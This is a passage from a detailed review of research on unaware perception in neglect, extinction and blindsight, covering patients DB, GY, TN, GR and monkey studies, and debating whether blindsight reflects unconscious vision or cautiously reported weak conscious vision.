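|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, left | 0.319 | 0.194 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Patients, right | 0.750 | 0.163 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Healthy people, left | 0.906 | 0.049 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Healthy people, right | 0.879 | 0.080 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The patients' estimated awareness of pictures on the left was not significantly above zero. Yet they gave the forbidden name on 19% of those trials, compared with 7% when no real picture had appeared. This significant difference (p < .05) is the experiment's best evidence for unaware perception. Esterman and colleagues also report that U was significantly above zero, but this is weaker evidence. A person who perceived nothing would still sometimes give the picture's name by chance, which would put U above zero.

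Unaware perception on the left also appeared weaker in the patients (0.22) than in healthy people (0.34), which is surprising because earlier experiments had found normal priming from neglected pictures. Esterman and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A few features of a picture may be enough to activate a broad network of related ideas and so speed the response to a related word. To name the picture, the brain must combine those features into a particular object, which they suggest neglect prevents. In another experiment, patients with neglect searched normally for a single feature on the left but poorly for a combination of features.

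This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 1996 result from members of the same group, in which patients seemed to register every letter of a neglected word, though words and pictures may differ in this respect. The reduction itself is also uncertain, because the experimenters could not test it statistically. Many healthy people never gave a forbidden name, so the experimenters could not estimate U for each person and instead calculated one value for all the healthy people together. For pictures on the left, that value is based on only 11 forbidden names in 224 trials. If there had been 7, the estimate would have been about 0.25, close to the patients' 0.22.

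Forbidden names can also have other causes. The patients gave nearly as many for pictures on the right, most of which they were aware of. Some may have known what the picture was but failed to suppress its name, and the calculation would count such a trial as unaware perception. At least three of the patients had frontal damage, which can make it hard to hold back a response. A patient may also suspect that he saw a train but feel too unsure to reject the word. The exclusion task thus depends on how confident people must be before they act on what they saw, which is also a problem when researchers use the task in blindsight.

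### Brain responses to unnoticed faces

In extinction, unlike blindsight, the main route from the eye to the visual cortex is usually intact. Gazzaniga and colleagues therefore see no need for a secondary visual system to explain what these patients can do with items they don't notice. Brain scans support this view. Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues (2000, *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere*) scanned GK, a patient with a small area of damage in the right parietal lobe, while faces and houses appeared on the left, on the right or on both sides. He pressed a button to show where he had seen something.

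When items appeared on both sides, GK usually reported only the one on the right. Rees and colleagues compared these trials with trials on which an item appeared only on the right. His report was the same on both, but the missed items produced additional activity in the primary visual cortex and neighbouring areas of the right hemisphere. This activity resembled, in location and timing, the response to a single item on the left, which he could see. Missed faces also activated part of the right fusiform gyrus more than missed houses did, though only at a lenient statistical threshold.

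The same group found stronger evidence for that last finding when it retested GK with more frequent trials. Another patient, CW, also showed some response to missed faces, but again only at a lenient threshold, and just beside the fusiform area that responded to faces he saw. *Neural correlates of consciousness* (Rees, 2014) describes another experiment in which GK's left amygdala responded differently to fearful and neutral faces on the left, whether or not he noticed them. The right hemisphere first receives input from the left half of the visual field, so information about a missed face's expression had reached a structure involved in emotion in the opposite hemisphere.

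Patients miss the left-hand item on only some trials, so researchers can also compare those trials with the ones on which they notice it. CW missed 68% of the left-hand faces on two-sided trials. When he noticed one, activity was higher in his right primary visual cortex, in the fusiform gyrus on both sides, and in the parietal and frontal lobes of the undamaged left hemisphere. Activity in the fusiform gyrus also rose and fell more closely in step with activity in those parietal and frontal areas. GK, who by then missed the left-hand item on only 28% of trials, showed a similar increase. Driver and colleagues suggest that a stimulus reaches awareness through interaction between the visual areas and a parietal and frontal network, and that parietal damage disrupts this interaction.

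These comparisons cannot establish that the network produces awareness. When GK noticed both items he also pressed a different button, so some of the extra activity may reflect his decision and response. The stronger activity in visual cortex could simply arise because the signal varies from trial to trial and patients notice the stimulus when the signal happens to be strong. On that view, a missed face is perceived weakly, and no separate kind of processing is necessary.

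Electrical recordings suggest weaker signals for missed stimuli. Two early waves, the P1 and N1, appeared over GK's damaged hemisphere when he reported both items but seemed to be absent when he missed the one on the left. Driver and colleagues think this is compatible with the scans, since abnormal early processing may still pass information on to later areas. In CW, missed faces produced some sign of the N170, a wave typical of faces. GK showed no N170 to missed faces, but he also showed none over the right hemisphere to faces he could see, so its absence is weak evidence about what he had registered.

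Even a strong and specific brain response would not amount to covert knowledge. The retina also responds differently to a face and a house, but we would not say it knows which is which. The scans show that a researcher could extract information about the missed stimulus from the patient's brain, but covert knowledge requires that the information also affect what the patient does. The amygdala result comes closer, because the information had travelled far beyond the retina, but it need not have changed the patient's behaviour.

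The 2024 review *Have I Been Touched?* points out that the imaging studies did not directly test whether patients were processing the missed stimuli implicitly. An experimenter could test this by scanning patients during a priming task. If missed faces that produced a stronger fusiform response also produced more priming, this would be evidence that the response contributed to the patient's behaviour.

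## Patient DB: correct guesses about stimuli reported as unseen

Extinction usually spares the main route from the eye to the visual cortex, but in blindsight the damage is at the end of that route, so it is harder to explain how patients respond to anything in the blind region. In 1973, Pöppel, Held and Frost briefly flashed a light at different places in the blind regions of war veterans and asked them to look towards it. The veterans said they could not see the flashes, but they moved their eyes when encouraged. *Blindsight in hindsight* (Weiskrantz, 2010) reports a weak positive correlation between the light's position and where they looked, at least for lights within about 25° of the centre of gaze.

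The result was interesting because of earlier work on monkeys. Without a primary visual cortex, they could still reach for objects, and one of them, Helen, could find her way through an obstacle course. Most neurologists nevertheless believed that people with such damage were completely blind in the affected part of the visual field. But neurologists had asked patients what they saw, whereas experimenters had trained monkeys to choose between alternatives. Weiskrantz and his colleagues decided to give a patient the kind of test used with monkeys.

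### Pointing, lines and shapes

DB had a tangle of abnormal blood vessels at the back of his right hemisphere. In 1973, surgeons removed it along with tissue from the back of the brain to about 6 cm forward, which they thought included most of the area containing the primary visual cortex (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007, *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*). The operation relieved his symptoms but left him blind in the left half of his visual field. Michael Sanders, an eye surgeon, then noticed that DB could locate an outstretched hand on that side more accurately than someone blind there should.

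In 1974, Weiskrantz, Warrington, Sanders and Marshall reported that DB's eye movements confirmed the result from the veterans. He could also point to targets, tell apart lines of different orientations and distinguish an X from an O, all in the region where he said he saw nothing. He was as surprised by his success as the experimenters were.

DB did report some feeling about the stimuli, however. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips quotes him as having a "feeling" that a line pointed one way or the other, or that a figure was "smooth" (the O) or "jagged" (the X). When he had to call a light red or green, he said "green" if he had a stronger feeling that something was there and "red" if he felt that nothing was.

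Weiskrantz later concluded that DB could not discriminate form and had told an X from an O by the orientation of their lines. In experiments published in 1987, DB performed at chance when the figures he had to tell apart contained lines of matching orientations. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from a rectangle unless the rectangle was extremely long. When two figures appeared together in his blind field, each an X or an O, he could not say whether they were the same.

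The pointing result has held up better. More than thirty years after the first study, Carey, Trevethan and colleagues (2012), in *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?*, repeated the test with modern equipment. DB looked at a cross while a small striped patch appeared for a tenth of a second at one of four places in his blind field, 7° apart along a diagonal. When the cross disappeared, he touched the screen where he thought the patch had been. He reported no experience of the patches on any trial, yet he missed by 2.74° on average, compared with 2.47° for five people of his age who could see them. Someone with no information about the target would miss by at least 7° on average, even using the best strategy of always pointing near the middle of the row. The comparison group was too small to rule out a modest difference between DB and normal sight, but he was certainly not guessing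 at random.

### Scattered light, unsteady fixation and spared cortex

Campion, Latto and Smith argued in 1983 that such results might have ordinary causes, such as light from a bright target scattering inside the eye onto the part of the retina that serves the good half of the visual field. This explanation can be tested at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, because the disc has no light receptors and is therefore blind in everyone. If scattered light were enough for a correct guess, patients should also detect a target that falls on the disc, because light scatters from there too. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, reports that they cannot, although they reliably detect the same target in the blind region around the disc.

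That control answers the objection for detection but not for pointing. A patient might judge the direction of an unseen lamp from a faint glow that is brighter on one side, and nobody had used the optic disc to test this. Carey and colleagues dealt with the problem by using a patch of light and dark stripes whose average brightness equalled the background's, so that it added no overall glow to the rest of the eye.

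A patient who glances to the left brings the target into the part of the visual field where the patient can see. Gazzaniga and colleagues complained in 1994 that many experiments on DB had not monitored his eye movements, so readers had to trust that the stimuli fell where the experimenters intended. The 2007 and 2012 experiments monitored his eye movements. The patches in the pointing test also disappeared too quickly for DB to look at them.

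Spared cortex is harder to rule out. Gazzaniga and colleagues studied CLT, a man who had had a stroke in his right occipital lobe, using a device that kept images steady on the retina when his eyes moved. They found an island of vision about 1° wide in his blind field. He could say which of two intervals contained a stimulus there but reported no awareness of it, and he could detect nothing in the surrounding area. A surviving patch of primary visual cortex would explain such a small island better than a second visual system, which should cover a wider area. They also tested a woman whose surgeons had removed her primary visual cortex but spared the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. She performed at chance when she tried to look at targets in her blind field.

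DB's scans cannot settle the question. Metal clips left by surgeons rule out magnetic resonance imaging, and a CT scan in 2002 confirmed damage to the upper part of the region but showed little of the lower part. The extent of his blindness has also varied. Some vision returned in the upper left of his visual field in 1976, and by 1994 Gazzaniga and colleagues described a blind area that had shrunk to the lower left, with a patch of partial vision inside it. Standard tests in 2003 again showed blindness across the whole left half of the field. Trevethan and colleagues, and Carey and colleagues, therefore tested only the lower left, which they describe as consistently blind. Phillips thinks that DB may no longer be a pure case of blindsight, if he ever was one, and cites reports that he experienced afterimages and recovered some sight.

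The best evidence that blindsight does not always need spared cortex comes from other patients. GY, the second much-studied case, could follow a moving spot with his hand anywhere in his blind field. Explaining this by islands of spared cortex would require many of them close together, and tests like those on CLT found none in GY. Some people can also point to unseen targets after surgeons have removed the cortex of an entire hemisphere. Gazzaniga and colleagues reply that the remaining hemisphere may have reorganised itself after early damage, and that these patients can usually report the experience behind their answers. These patients therefore show that vision can survive without any primary visual cortex on the damaged side, but they are weaker evidence that it survives without awareness.

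### Routes around the primary visual cortex

The retina sends fibres to ten places in the primate brain. The largest bundle goes to the lateral geniculate nucleus in the thalamus, which relays signals to the primary visual cortex. Weiskrantz points out that the other bundles together still contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

Three routes could carry visual information past the damage:

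- **Through the superior colliculus.** Fibres run from the retina to the colliculus, then to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, and on to visual areas outside the primary visual cortex.
- **Directly through the pulvinar.** Some retinal fibres reach the pulvinar without passing through the colliculus.
- **Through the lateral geniculate nucleus.** Most of its cells die after damage to the primary visual cortex, but some survive and connect directly to other visual areas, including V5, which processes motion.

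In monkeys, cells in V5 still respond to visual stimuli after the loss of the primary visual cortex, so at least one of these routes must work. The evidence for the colliculus in people is indirect. A stimulus in the blind field can change how a person responds to one in the intact field, even though the person reports only the second. Tamietto and colleagues found in 2009 that this effect was smaller in a blindsight patient, and activity in the colliculus was lower, when the unseen stimulus had a colour to which the colliculus is insensitive.

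The same insensitivity is a reason to think that the colliculus cannot account for all blindsight abilities. Some patients can correctly guess which of two wavelengths of light has appeared, while insisting that they experience no colour. Weiskrantz considers the surviving cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus a plausible source of this ability.

Researchers can test a route more directly in monkeys by temporarily inactivating part of it. Schmid and colleagues reported in 2010 that inactivating the lateral geniculate nucleus abolished both the detection of targets in the affected field and the response of the remaining visual cortex. Kinoshita and colleagues found in 2019 that blocking the path from the colliculus to the pulvinar impaired eye movements towards such targets. In 2021, Takakuwa and colleagues compared the two thalamic structures in the same task and found that inactivating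 either the pulvinar or the lateral geniculate nucleus on the damaged side made the monkeys worse at looking towards targets in the affected field. This suggests that neither structure can fully support the ability alone.

Takakuwa and colleagues also inactivated the pulvinar on the healthy side, with no clear effect on eye movements. They suggest that the pulvinar on the damaged side became important only after the injury, as the brain adapted. A healthy brain may therefore be a poor guide to which pathway a patient uses. These monkeys had to make simple eye movements, and other tasks, such as discriminating wavelengths, may depend on each pathway to a different degree.

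The anatomy may also explain why so few patients show blindsight. All three routes end in visual areas close to the primary visual cortex, and in people, damage from a stroke or injury is rarely confined to that cortex, so the event that blinds the patient may also destroy the areas those routes supply. Weiskrantz adds that whether a patient shows blindsight can depend critically on the stimulus. GY performed at chance with a patch of light that appeared gradually, but was almost perfect when it appeared slightly faster. A laboratory that used only the slower patch would have missed his blindsight.

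### Monkeys that classified a light as a blank

Helen's success on the obstacle course could mean that she saw the obstacles as a healthy monkey does, or that she only responded to them, as DB did to his targets. Cowey and Stoerig designed an experiment in 1995 to distinguish these possibilities. Their monkeys had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. In the first task, the monkeys had to show where a light appeared in the affected field, and they did this very well.

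In the second task, a light appeared in the intact field on only some trials. The monkeys learned to respond to the light when it appeared and to press a separate panel when it did not. Cowey and Stoerig then occasionally presented a light in the affected field. The monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel, although they could locate such lights in the first task.

A person with blindsight can say "I saw nothing", but an animal or a baby needs another way to report this. Accurate localisation alone cannot show whether the subject is aware of the light, since DB was also accurate about stimuli he reported as unseen. Cowey and Stoerig therefore added a second response, with which the monkey classified what had happened on the trial. In principle, the method works for any subject that can learn both responses. Allen-Hermanson notes in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*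 that many have taken the result to establish a difference between conscious and unconscious vision in primates, which would make it important for the study of animal consciousness.

However, pressing the "no light" panel does not mean "I had no experience" to a monkey, which has learned only which response goes with which trials in the intact field. It may see the light in the affected field but choose "no light" as the better match because the light looks so different from those used in training. Similarly, a person trained to press one button for a bright flash and another for a blank screen might well press the second button when shown a faint flicker at the edge of the screen.

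The two tasks also differ in the same way as the two questions put to DB. The first forces a choice between places, while the second allows the monkey to treat a weak signal as no stimulus. In a follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), Cowey and Stoerig found that sensitivity in the affected field was lower by 0.3 to 1.5 log units, so a light there had to be between 2 and about 32 times brighter to be equally detectable. When lights were well above this threshold, the monkeys located them almost perfectly.

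Such accurate performance makes it less likely that the monkeys pressed "no light" because the signal was too faint. A stronger test would add dim lights in the intact field that the monkeys could locate only as well as those in the affected field. If they classified the dim lights as lights and those in the affected field as blanks, faintness alone could not explain the difference. This result would still not prove that the monkeys had no experience of the lights in the affected field, because the lights might just look different on the two sides.

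### TN's walk and what it required him to know

DB always had an intact right visual field, so his healthy hemisphere may have been helping him. TN, who walked down the obstructed corridor in 2008, had damage to both hemispheres and so could not have compensated in this way, as de Gelder points out in The Scientist's *Blind man aces obstacle course*. According to Hanover College, TN was reluctant to walk without his cane, and a researcher followed him in case he stumbled. He sidestepped a box and avoided a tripod.

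TN might have heard the obstacles, since some blind people judge the position of objects from reflected sound. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* says this is impossible to exclude but extremely unlikely, because the experiment was silent. A simple check would be to repeat the walk with TN blindfolded. If he used vision the first time, he should then collide with the obstacles.

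If TN did use vision, he needed very little information about the objects. To get past one, he had to register that it blocked one side and that the other side was clear, but not whether it was a box, a tripod or a chair. De Gelder describes this kind of vision as being "for orienting and doing in the world, rather than for understanding". The walk is evidence that TN had covert information about where the obstacles were, but it doesn't show whether he had any about what they were. An experimenter could test this by stopping him in front of an object and asking him to choose between two names. DB's failure with shapes suggests that TN might do poorly, although the two men had different injuries.

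Milner and Goodale have a popular explanation of how vision can guide movement without recognition. They propose that a pathway from the visual cortex up into the parietal lobe controls actions from moment to moment, while a lower pathway supports conscious perception. The upper pathway keeps information only briefly. DF, a patient with damage to the lower pathway, can use vision to guide her hand even though she cannot recognise shapes, but she loses this skill if she has to wait two seconds after the object disappears. If DB's pointing depended on the upper pathway, a delay should ruin it too.

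Carey and colleagues made DB wait four seconds before pointing. His average error was 2.83°, almost the same as without a delay, and people with normal sight averaged 2.85°. He might have chosen a place when he heard the tone that accompanied each patch, then remembered his choice. In a second experiment, they removed the tone and presented the patch either early or late in the waiting period, so he did not know when to choose. They conclude that his pointing did not depend on choosing a place immediately. Either the upper pathway is not responsible for his pointing, or it can hold information for longer than the theory allows.

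DB retained the information for several seconds and could use it to point when the experimenters asked him to, so it did more than steer a movement already under way. But it was still information about a position, and a person can remember where something was without knowing what it was.

### Blindsight with and without a feeling

In his 2004 lecture *Fact, artefact, and myth about blindsight*, Cowey distinguishes two types of blindsight. In type 1, patients detect, locate or discriminate stimuli that they say they are completely unaware of. In type 2, they may be aware of the stimulus but say that the awareness is not visual. They might know that something moved, for example, without seeing anything move. The same person can show type 1 with one stimulus and type 2 with another, so the types do not divide patients into two groups.

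Weiskrantz introduced the distinction between type 1 and type 2 blindsight after some patients reported awareness of certain stimuli in the blind field, especially fast or high-contrast ones. Brogaard (2015) notes that this awareness often correlates with how well patients discriminate the stimuli. Some critics object that adding type 2 changes the definition of blindsight to accommodate unwelcome evidence, and that a feeling that tracks a stimulus may be poor conscious vision. Only type 1 fits the original claim of discrimination without any awareness.

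DB's reports in 2007 show how easily the classification can change. Trevethan and colleagues presented a faint striped patch for two seconds in one of two intervals, and DB had to say which. He also pressed one key if he had any awareness of the patch and another if he had none. In some sessions all the patches appeared on the same side, and in others the side varied randomly.

| Order of trials | Correct, blind field | Correct, sighted field | Blind-field trials with reported awareness |
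|---|---|---|---|
| One side at a time | 87% | 50% | 80% |
| Both sides mixed | 84% | 56% | None |

DB was better at detecting the patch in his blind field than in his sighted field, where he was at chance. Six people of his age averaged 57%, so his sighted field was not unusually poor. In tests at other contrasts, he could detect a patch of 6% contrast in his blind field but needed 12% in his sighted field. A uniformly dimmer version of normal sight could not produce this advantage. Phillips replies that damage can leave vision worse in most respects and better in a few, and that vision can be unusual without being unconscious.

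DB described the awareness he reported as "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen" and said it was nothing like sight. By Cowey's definitions, he had type 2 blindsight when the patches appeared on one side at a time and type 1 when the sides were mixed, although the patch was the same and his accuracy hardly changed.

The feeling may have disappeared, perhaps because he had to attend to both sides, or he may still have had it but stopped counting it as awareness. He found the sighted trials hard work because he was trying to see something, whereas the blind-field trials were "no problem, I'm just guessing". When the two kinds of trial were mixed, he may have looked for something visible on every trial and ignored a feeling he would otherwise have reported. In that case, his denials of any awareness would partly reflect how he understood the question.

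## Patient GY: unconscious vision or cautious reporting of weak vision

DB's changing reports may have depended partly on how much evidence he required before saying he was aware of something. Researchers have examined this possibility most closely in GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed almost all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere and left him blind on the right except near the centre of gaze. Phillips reports that he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. As an adult he took part in many experiments, and he could judge the direction of some movements in his blind field almost perfectly.

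### How caution can make a person seem blind

Suppose that a light appears on half the trials of a yes-no task. A patient says yes on 16% of the trials with a light and on 2% of those without one. The z values are −0.99 and −2.05, so

d′ = −0.99 − (−2.05) = 1.06

c = −(−0.99 − 2.05)/2 = 1.52

This patient misses 84% of the lights and answers correctly on only 57% of all trials. Now suppose he is forced to choose which of two intervals contained the light. The evidence in the two intervals differs by d′ on average, but both contribute noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 instead of 1. The proportion of correct answers is therefore the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2, which is 0.75 here and gives 77%.

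The patient looks almost blind in the first task but guesses well in the second, although the signal is equally strong in both. Good guessing with few reports is therefore not evidence of a second, unconscious signal. The calculation also doesn't prove that the patient experiences the light at all.

GY was even more cautious than this imaginary patient. Azzopardi and Cowey reported in 1998 that his criterion was 1.867 in a yes-no task. It was close to zero in a forced choice, and also when he had to say yes if he saw something and guess if he did not. If his d′ were 1, he would report only about 9% of targets at a criterion of 1.867, but he would get 76% right in a forced choice. Phillips compares GY with healthy people who tried to detect briefly visible shapes. Many of them were cautious too, especially those with low sensitivity, and GY's combination of sensitivity and criterion was extreme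 but not entirely unlike theirs.

### Yes-no and forced-choice sensitivity in GY

If caution were the whole explanation, GY's sensitivity should be the same in the yes-no and forced-choice tasks after correcting for his criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in 1997, using graded answers so that they did not have to assume that the evidence has the same spread with and without a target (Michel and Lau, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*). The two estimates of sensitivity agreed in normal observers and in GY's intact field. For static targets in his blind field, however, his sensitivity was higher in the forced-choice task.

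The 1998 experiments repeated the comparison with static and moving targets. Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* describes the static targets as black-and-white gratings at four contrasts between 65% and 95%. GY was more sensitive to these in the forced choice at every contrast. With moving bars and moving clusters of dots, his sensitivity did not differ significantly between the tasks. Caution alone could therefore explain why he denied seeing moving targets that he detected well, but not his results with static ones.

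Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed that his criterion for static targets was unstable as well as high. The standard calculation assumes a criterion that stays the same from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of s, the yes-no task gives an apparent sensitivity of

d′/√(1 + s²)

If s is 1, a true d′ of 1.5 would appear to be 1.06. The forced choice, which needs no such criterion, would still give 1.5. GY's answers also depended on his previous answers in a way that fits an unstable criterion.

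Phillips explains why the criterion would be unstable only for static targets with a theory that people keep their criterion steady by relying on past experience with similar stimuli. Most people can judge small departures from the vertical more consistently than departures from an angle of 13°, because they have spent their lives looking at upright things. GY relied on his good field in daily life, so he had little experience of using static stimuli in the blind one, though he may have made more use of movement there.

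Michel and Lau object that nobody has shown that such patients use movement in the blind field in daily life, or that they use it more than static stimuli. They offer the opposite explanation, that GY was sometimes aware of movement and this awareness gave him a fixed point for setting his criterion. In their view, static targets produced no experience to guide him, so his criterion shifted.

Both explanations fit the existing results equally well, and their proponents devised them after seeing those results. Phillips does make two tentative but testable predictions. Healthy people should develop an unstable criterion after many hours of random feedback, and also when they must use a severely degraded kind of vision they have never needed before. A more direct test would give a patient like GY weeks of yes-no practice with accurate feedback on static targets. If lack of experience causes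 the instability, the gap between the two tasks should shrink.

Phillips also questions the assumption that the two tasks are related by a factor of √2, and cites experiments on healthy people in which the relation failed. Those experiments are a good reason to be cautious about the method in general, but they don't explain GY's results well, since the relation held in his good field and in the control group.

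Monkeys show the same gap. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side, using identical stimuli in a forced-choice and a yes-no task. Sensitivity in the affected field was significantly higher in the forced-choice task. Barely visible stimuli in the normal field produced no such difference, so faintness alone does not explain it. This strengthens the case that blindsight differs from ordinary vision near its limit, a point on which Cowey and Stoerig's earlier experiment was weak. But the monkeys' criterion may have been unstable too, and an unusual difference in sensitivity between two tasks does not establish that the animals had no experience of the targets.

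Brogaard and Gatzia defend unconscious vision by arguing that a forced choice is free of response bias, so bias cannot have produced GY's success in it. Phillips agrees that the success is real. He doubts the other half of the dissociation, GY's denials of visual experience, because they come from questions that do allow bias, and unbiased forced-choice results don't rule out bias in those answers.

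### Bets on the answers

In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried to measure GY's awareness without asking him about it. He said whether a target had appeared and then bet on his answer. He was right on 70% of trials but, by Phillips's account, bet optimally on only 48%. The experimenters took this as evidence that he did not know when he was right.

Cautious betting could have the same result. Suppose that a correct answer wins the stake, a wrong one loses it, and the person dislikes a loss twice as much as he enjoys an equal gain. He will then bet high only when he is more than two-thirds sure. Someone who saw the target faintly and was 60% sure of most answers would bet low on them, as would someone who saw nothing. Also, a person who is right on 70% of trials earns the most by betting high every time, whether or not he is aware of anything. Since good betting would not have shown awareness,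 it is hard to treat poor betting as proof of unawareness.

In a second experiment, in 2011, Persaud and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using weaker stimuli in GY's good field, so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. If the signal was equally strong on both sides, he must have required about 1.7 standard deviations more evidence to report awareness on the blind side. Yet he bet high equally often in both fields. Michel and Lau conclude that he was no more averse to losses on the blind side, and that a cautious personality, tiredness or boredom cannot explain the difference in reported awareness, since these would have affected both sides.

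In the blind field, however, his bets were less closely related to his accuracy. He seems to have known that he generally did well there without knowing which answers were right. He could have learned that he did well from years of taking part in experiments, without being aware of the stimulus. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (2026) still cites his willingness to bet as a case of confidence without awareness.

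Phillips has two replies to the weaker link between bets and accuracy. First, healthy people also judge their own accuracy imperfectly, perhaps because information fades or picks up noise between the answer and the bet. This reply is incomplete, because it does not explain why GY would lose more information in the blind field than in the sighted one. Second, GY's bets in the blind field seemed to follow his accuracy better than chance, which is a problem for the view that he had no awareness there.

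*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023) suggests how a weak signal could have this effect. It reports a simulated lesion in a neural network trained to classify images and rate its confidence. With activity in the first layer reduced to 1% of normal, the network still discriminated well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. Damage to a single processing stream can therefore separate performance from confidence, without a second stream for unconscious vision. This only partly supports Phillips, because Michel and Lau can accept a single stream and still hold that the damage removes awareness. Their view requires only a signal that guides choices without producing experience.

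### Choosing the place where the target was not

Persaud and Cowey (2008) used an exclusion task, in which a person has to avoid the response that the stimulus suggests. A grating appeared in either the upper or the lower part of one visual field, and GY had to choose the part where it had not appeared. As the contrast rose, he did this better in his good field but worse in his blind field. At high contrast in the blind field, he chose the grating's actual location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that he must have processed the location unconsciously, since he would have used conscious information to avoid it.

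Phillips suggests that GY followed a simple rule: choose the more likely location as usual, but switch to the other one after clearly seeing the grating. Because this criterion for seeing is so strict, he would hardly ever switch. This fits the scores, since switching on 2% of trials would lower the score from 64% to 62%. But the rule is strange, because a person who has a faint impression of something in the upper part, and has to name the empty part, should say "lower" even if unsure. Under Phillips's rule, GY would do the opposite of what the experimenters asked whenever he was unsure.

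The unconscious vision account has a similar gap. GY chose slowly and deliberately, and he could use the information to select a location when asked for it. If unconscious information can guide a voluntary choice like this, the fact that it is unconscious doesn't explain why he couldn't reverse the choice. Testing healthy people could help decide between the accounts. If they see gratings faint enough to lower their ordinary score to 64%, and they also choose the grating's location when told to avoid it, weak vision would be enough to explain GY's results.

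### GR and the four-point scale

A person asked a yes-no question about awareness has to put every faint impression into one of two categories. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) gave their patient GR more options. She was a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a haemorrhage in the left occipital lobe. The experimenters first mapped the blind area by showing letters at fifty places on a screen. They then showed her a triangle, a circle or a square, and asked her to identify the shape and say whether she had seen it.

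In a third experiment, GR rated her experience on the four-level Perceptual Awareness Scale ("not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image"). The table gives her results for the 33 blind-area trials in each experiment. Brogaard and Gatzia reproduce the full set of ratings.

| Question | GR's report | Correct shape | Wrong shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen or not | Seen | 6 | 1 |
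| Seen or not | Not seen | 12 | 14 |
| Four-point scale | Clear image | 7 | 0 |
| Four-point scale | Almost clear image | 8 | 3 |
| Four-point scale | Weak glimpse | 3 | 9 |
| Four-point scale | Not seen | 0 | 3 |

GR identified 18 of the 33 shapes in both experiments, so the scale changed her reports but not her overall performance. With the yes-no question, she identified 12 of the 26 shapes she called unseen, which looks like blindsight. With the scale, she identified 15 of the 18 shapes she rated clear or almost clear, but only 3 of the other 15, fewer than the 5 expected from guessing. Overgaard and colleagues conclude that she had weak conscious vision and that, with the yes-no question, she said yes only to clear images.

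GR's results are good evidence that a yes-no question can miss awareness, but poor evidence about blindsight in general. Even with the yes-no question, her 12 correct answers out of 26 were not significantly above the 8.7 expected from guessing (p = .12, one-tailed), so she may not have had blindsight. The wording of the scale is also a problem, because Overgaard and colleagues explain "almost clear image" as "I think I know what was shown". If GR chose that level because she felt confident about the shape, her ratings would track her accuracy whatever she experienced. She would still differ from GY, whose confidence was a poor guide to his accuracy.

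Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, also compared two-option reports with a four-point scale, testing SL, a patient with a more carefully mapped lesion. Phillips points out that SL had called some weak experiences guesses when she had only two options, and that she never performed above chance when she reported no experience. Michel and Lau point out that she was at chance in four of the five tasks although she often reported a faint experience. In one condition of the orientation task, she reported a brief glimpse on 60.5% of trials but judged the orientation correctly on only 53% of those. Evidently a person can be aware that something appeared without being aware of the feature the experimenter asks about. SL therefore did not show discrimination without awareness, but her results are a reason not to assume that any reported glimpse explains a correct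 answer.

### Garric's patients and the five descriptions

Garric and colleagues (2019) combined both approaches in a group of patients with damage on one side. Phillips gives their number as eight, and *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* (2024) as seventeen. An X, an O or nothing appeared on one side of the screen. In the first task, patients said whether anything had appeared, and in the second, whether it was an X or an O. After each answer they chose one of five descriptions, which amounted to:

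1. Nothing seen.
2. Probably nothing seen, but unsure.
3. Something felt.
4. Something seen.
5. Something seen clearly enough to identify.

Garric and colleagues reported one patient, P2, who could tell the letters apart without being aware of them. Four others could not identify the letter, but their ratings differed between trials with a letter and trials without one, a pattern the researchers called blindsense. Three patients had no remaining ability.

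*Making sense of blindsense* (Phillips, 2020) disputes almost all of this. P2 chose the second or third description on more than half of the trials with a letter, so she did not deny all awareness. The descriptions also do not form a single scale, because a person who felt something but is certain she saw nothing should choose the third and reject the second. Phillips compared only the first two descriptions and found that P2 had chosen the second on 40% of her correct trials and 17% of her incorrect ones. Blindsense is not paradoxical, because a person can know that a letter has appeared without knowing which letter it was.

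Two of the patients illustrate the problem with extreme criteria. In the detection task, P7 never said yes, and P6 said yes correctly once and never incorrectly. Garric and colleagues calculated that neither had significant sensitivity. But as Stanislaw and Todorov's method shows, d′ has no reliable value when a hit rate or false-alarm rate is zero. Both patients' ratings did distinguish letters from blanks. The detection task probably underestimated their sensitivity because they would not say a plain yes but were willing to choose a milder description.

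The re-analysis is convincing for P6 and P7 but less so for P2. Her second task gave a result just above the conventional threshold for significance, and her ratings gave one just below it, which is not evidence of a real difference between them. But Phillips chose the comparison that produced the 40% and 17% after seeing the data, and it leaves out a description P2 used often. Her results are consistent with weak awareness but don't establish it. In reply, Garric and colleagues accepted that yes-no questions lead to very conservative answers and hide some conscious experience.

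### Phillips's case for weak conscious vision

Phillips's 2021 article extends this reasoning to blindsight as a whole. In his view, all of patients' deliberate discriminations depend on conscious vision, which is so weak and so unlike normal sight that they often decline to report it. He predicts that patients will report awareness when a change of question or circumstances lowers their criterion for reporting it, and that, if the criterion stays the same, they will report awareness more often when they perform better. The rival view, that an unconscious signal can guide patients' choices but never produces a report, gives no reason to expect either result.

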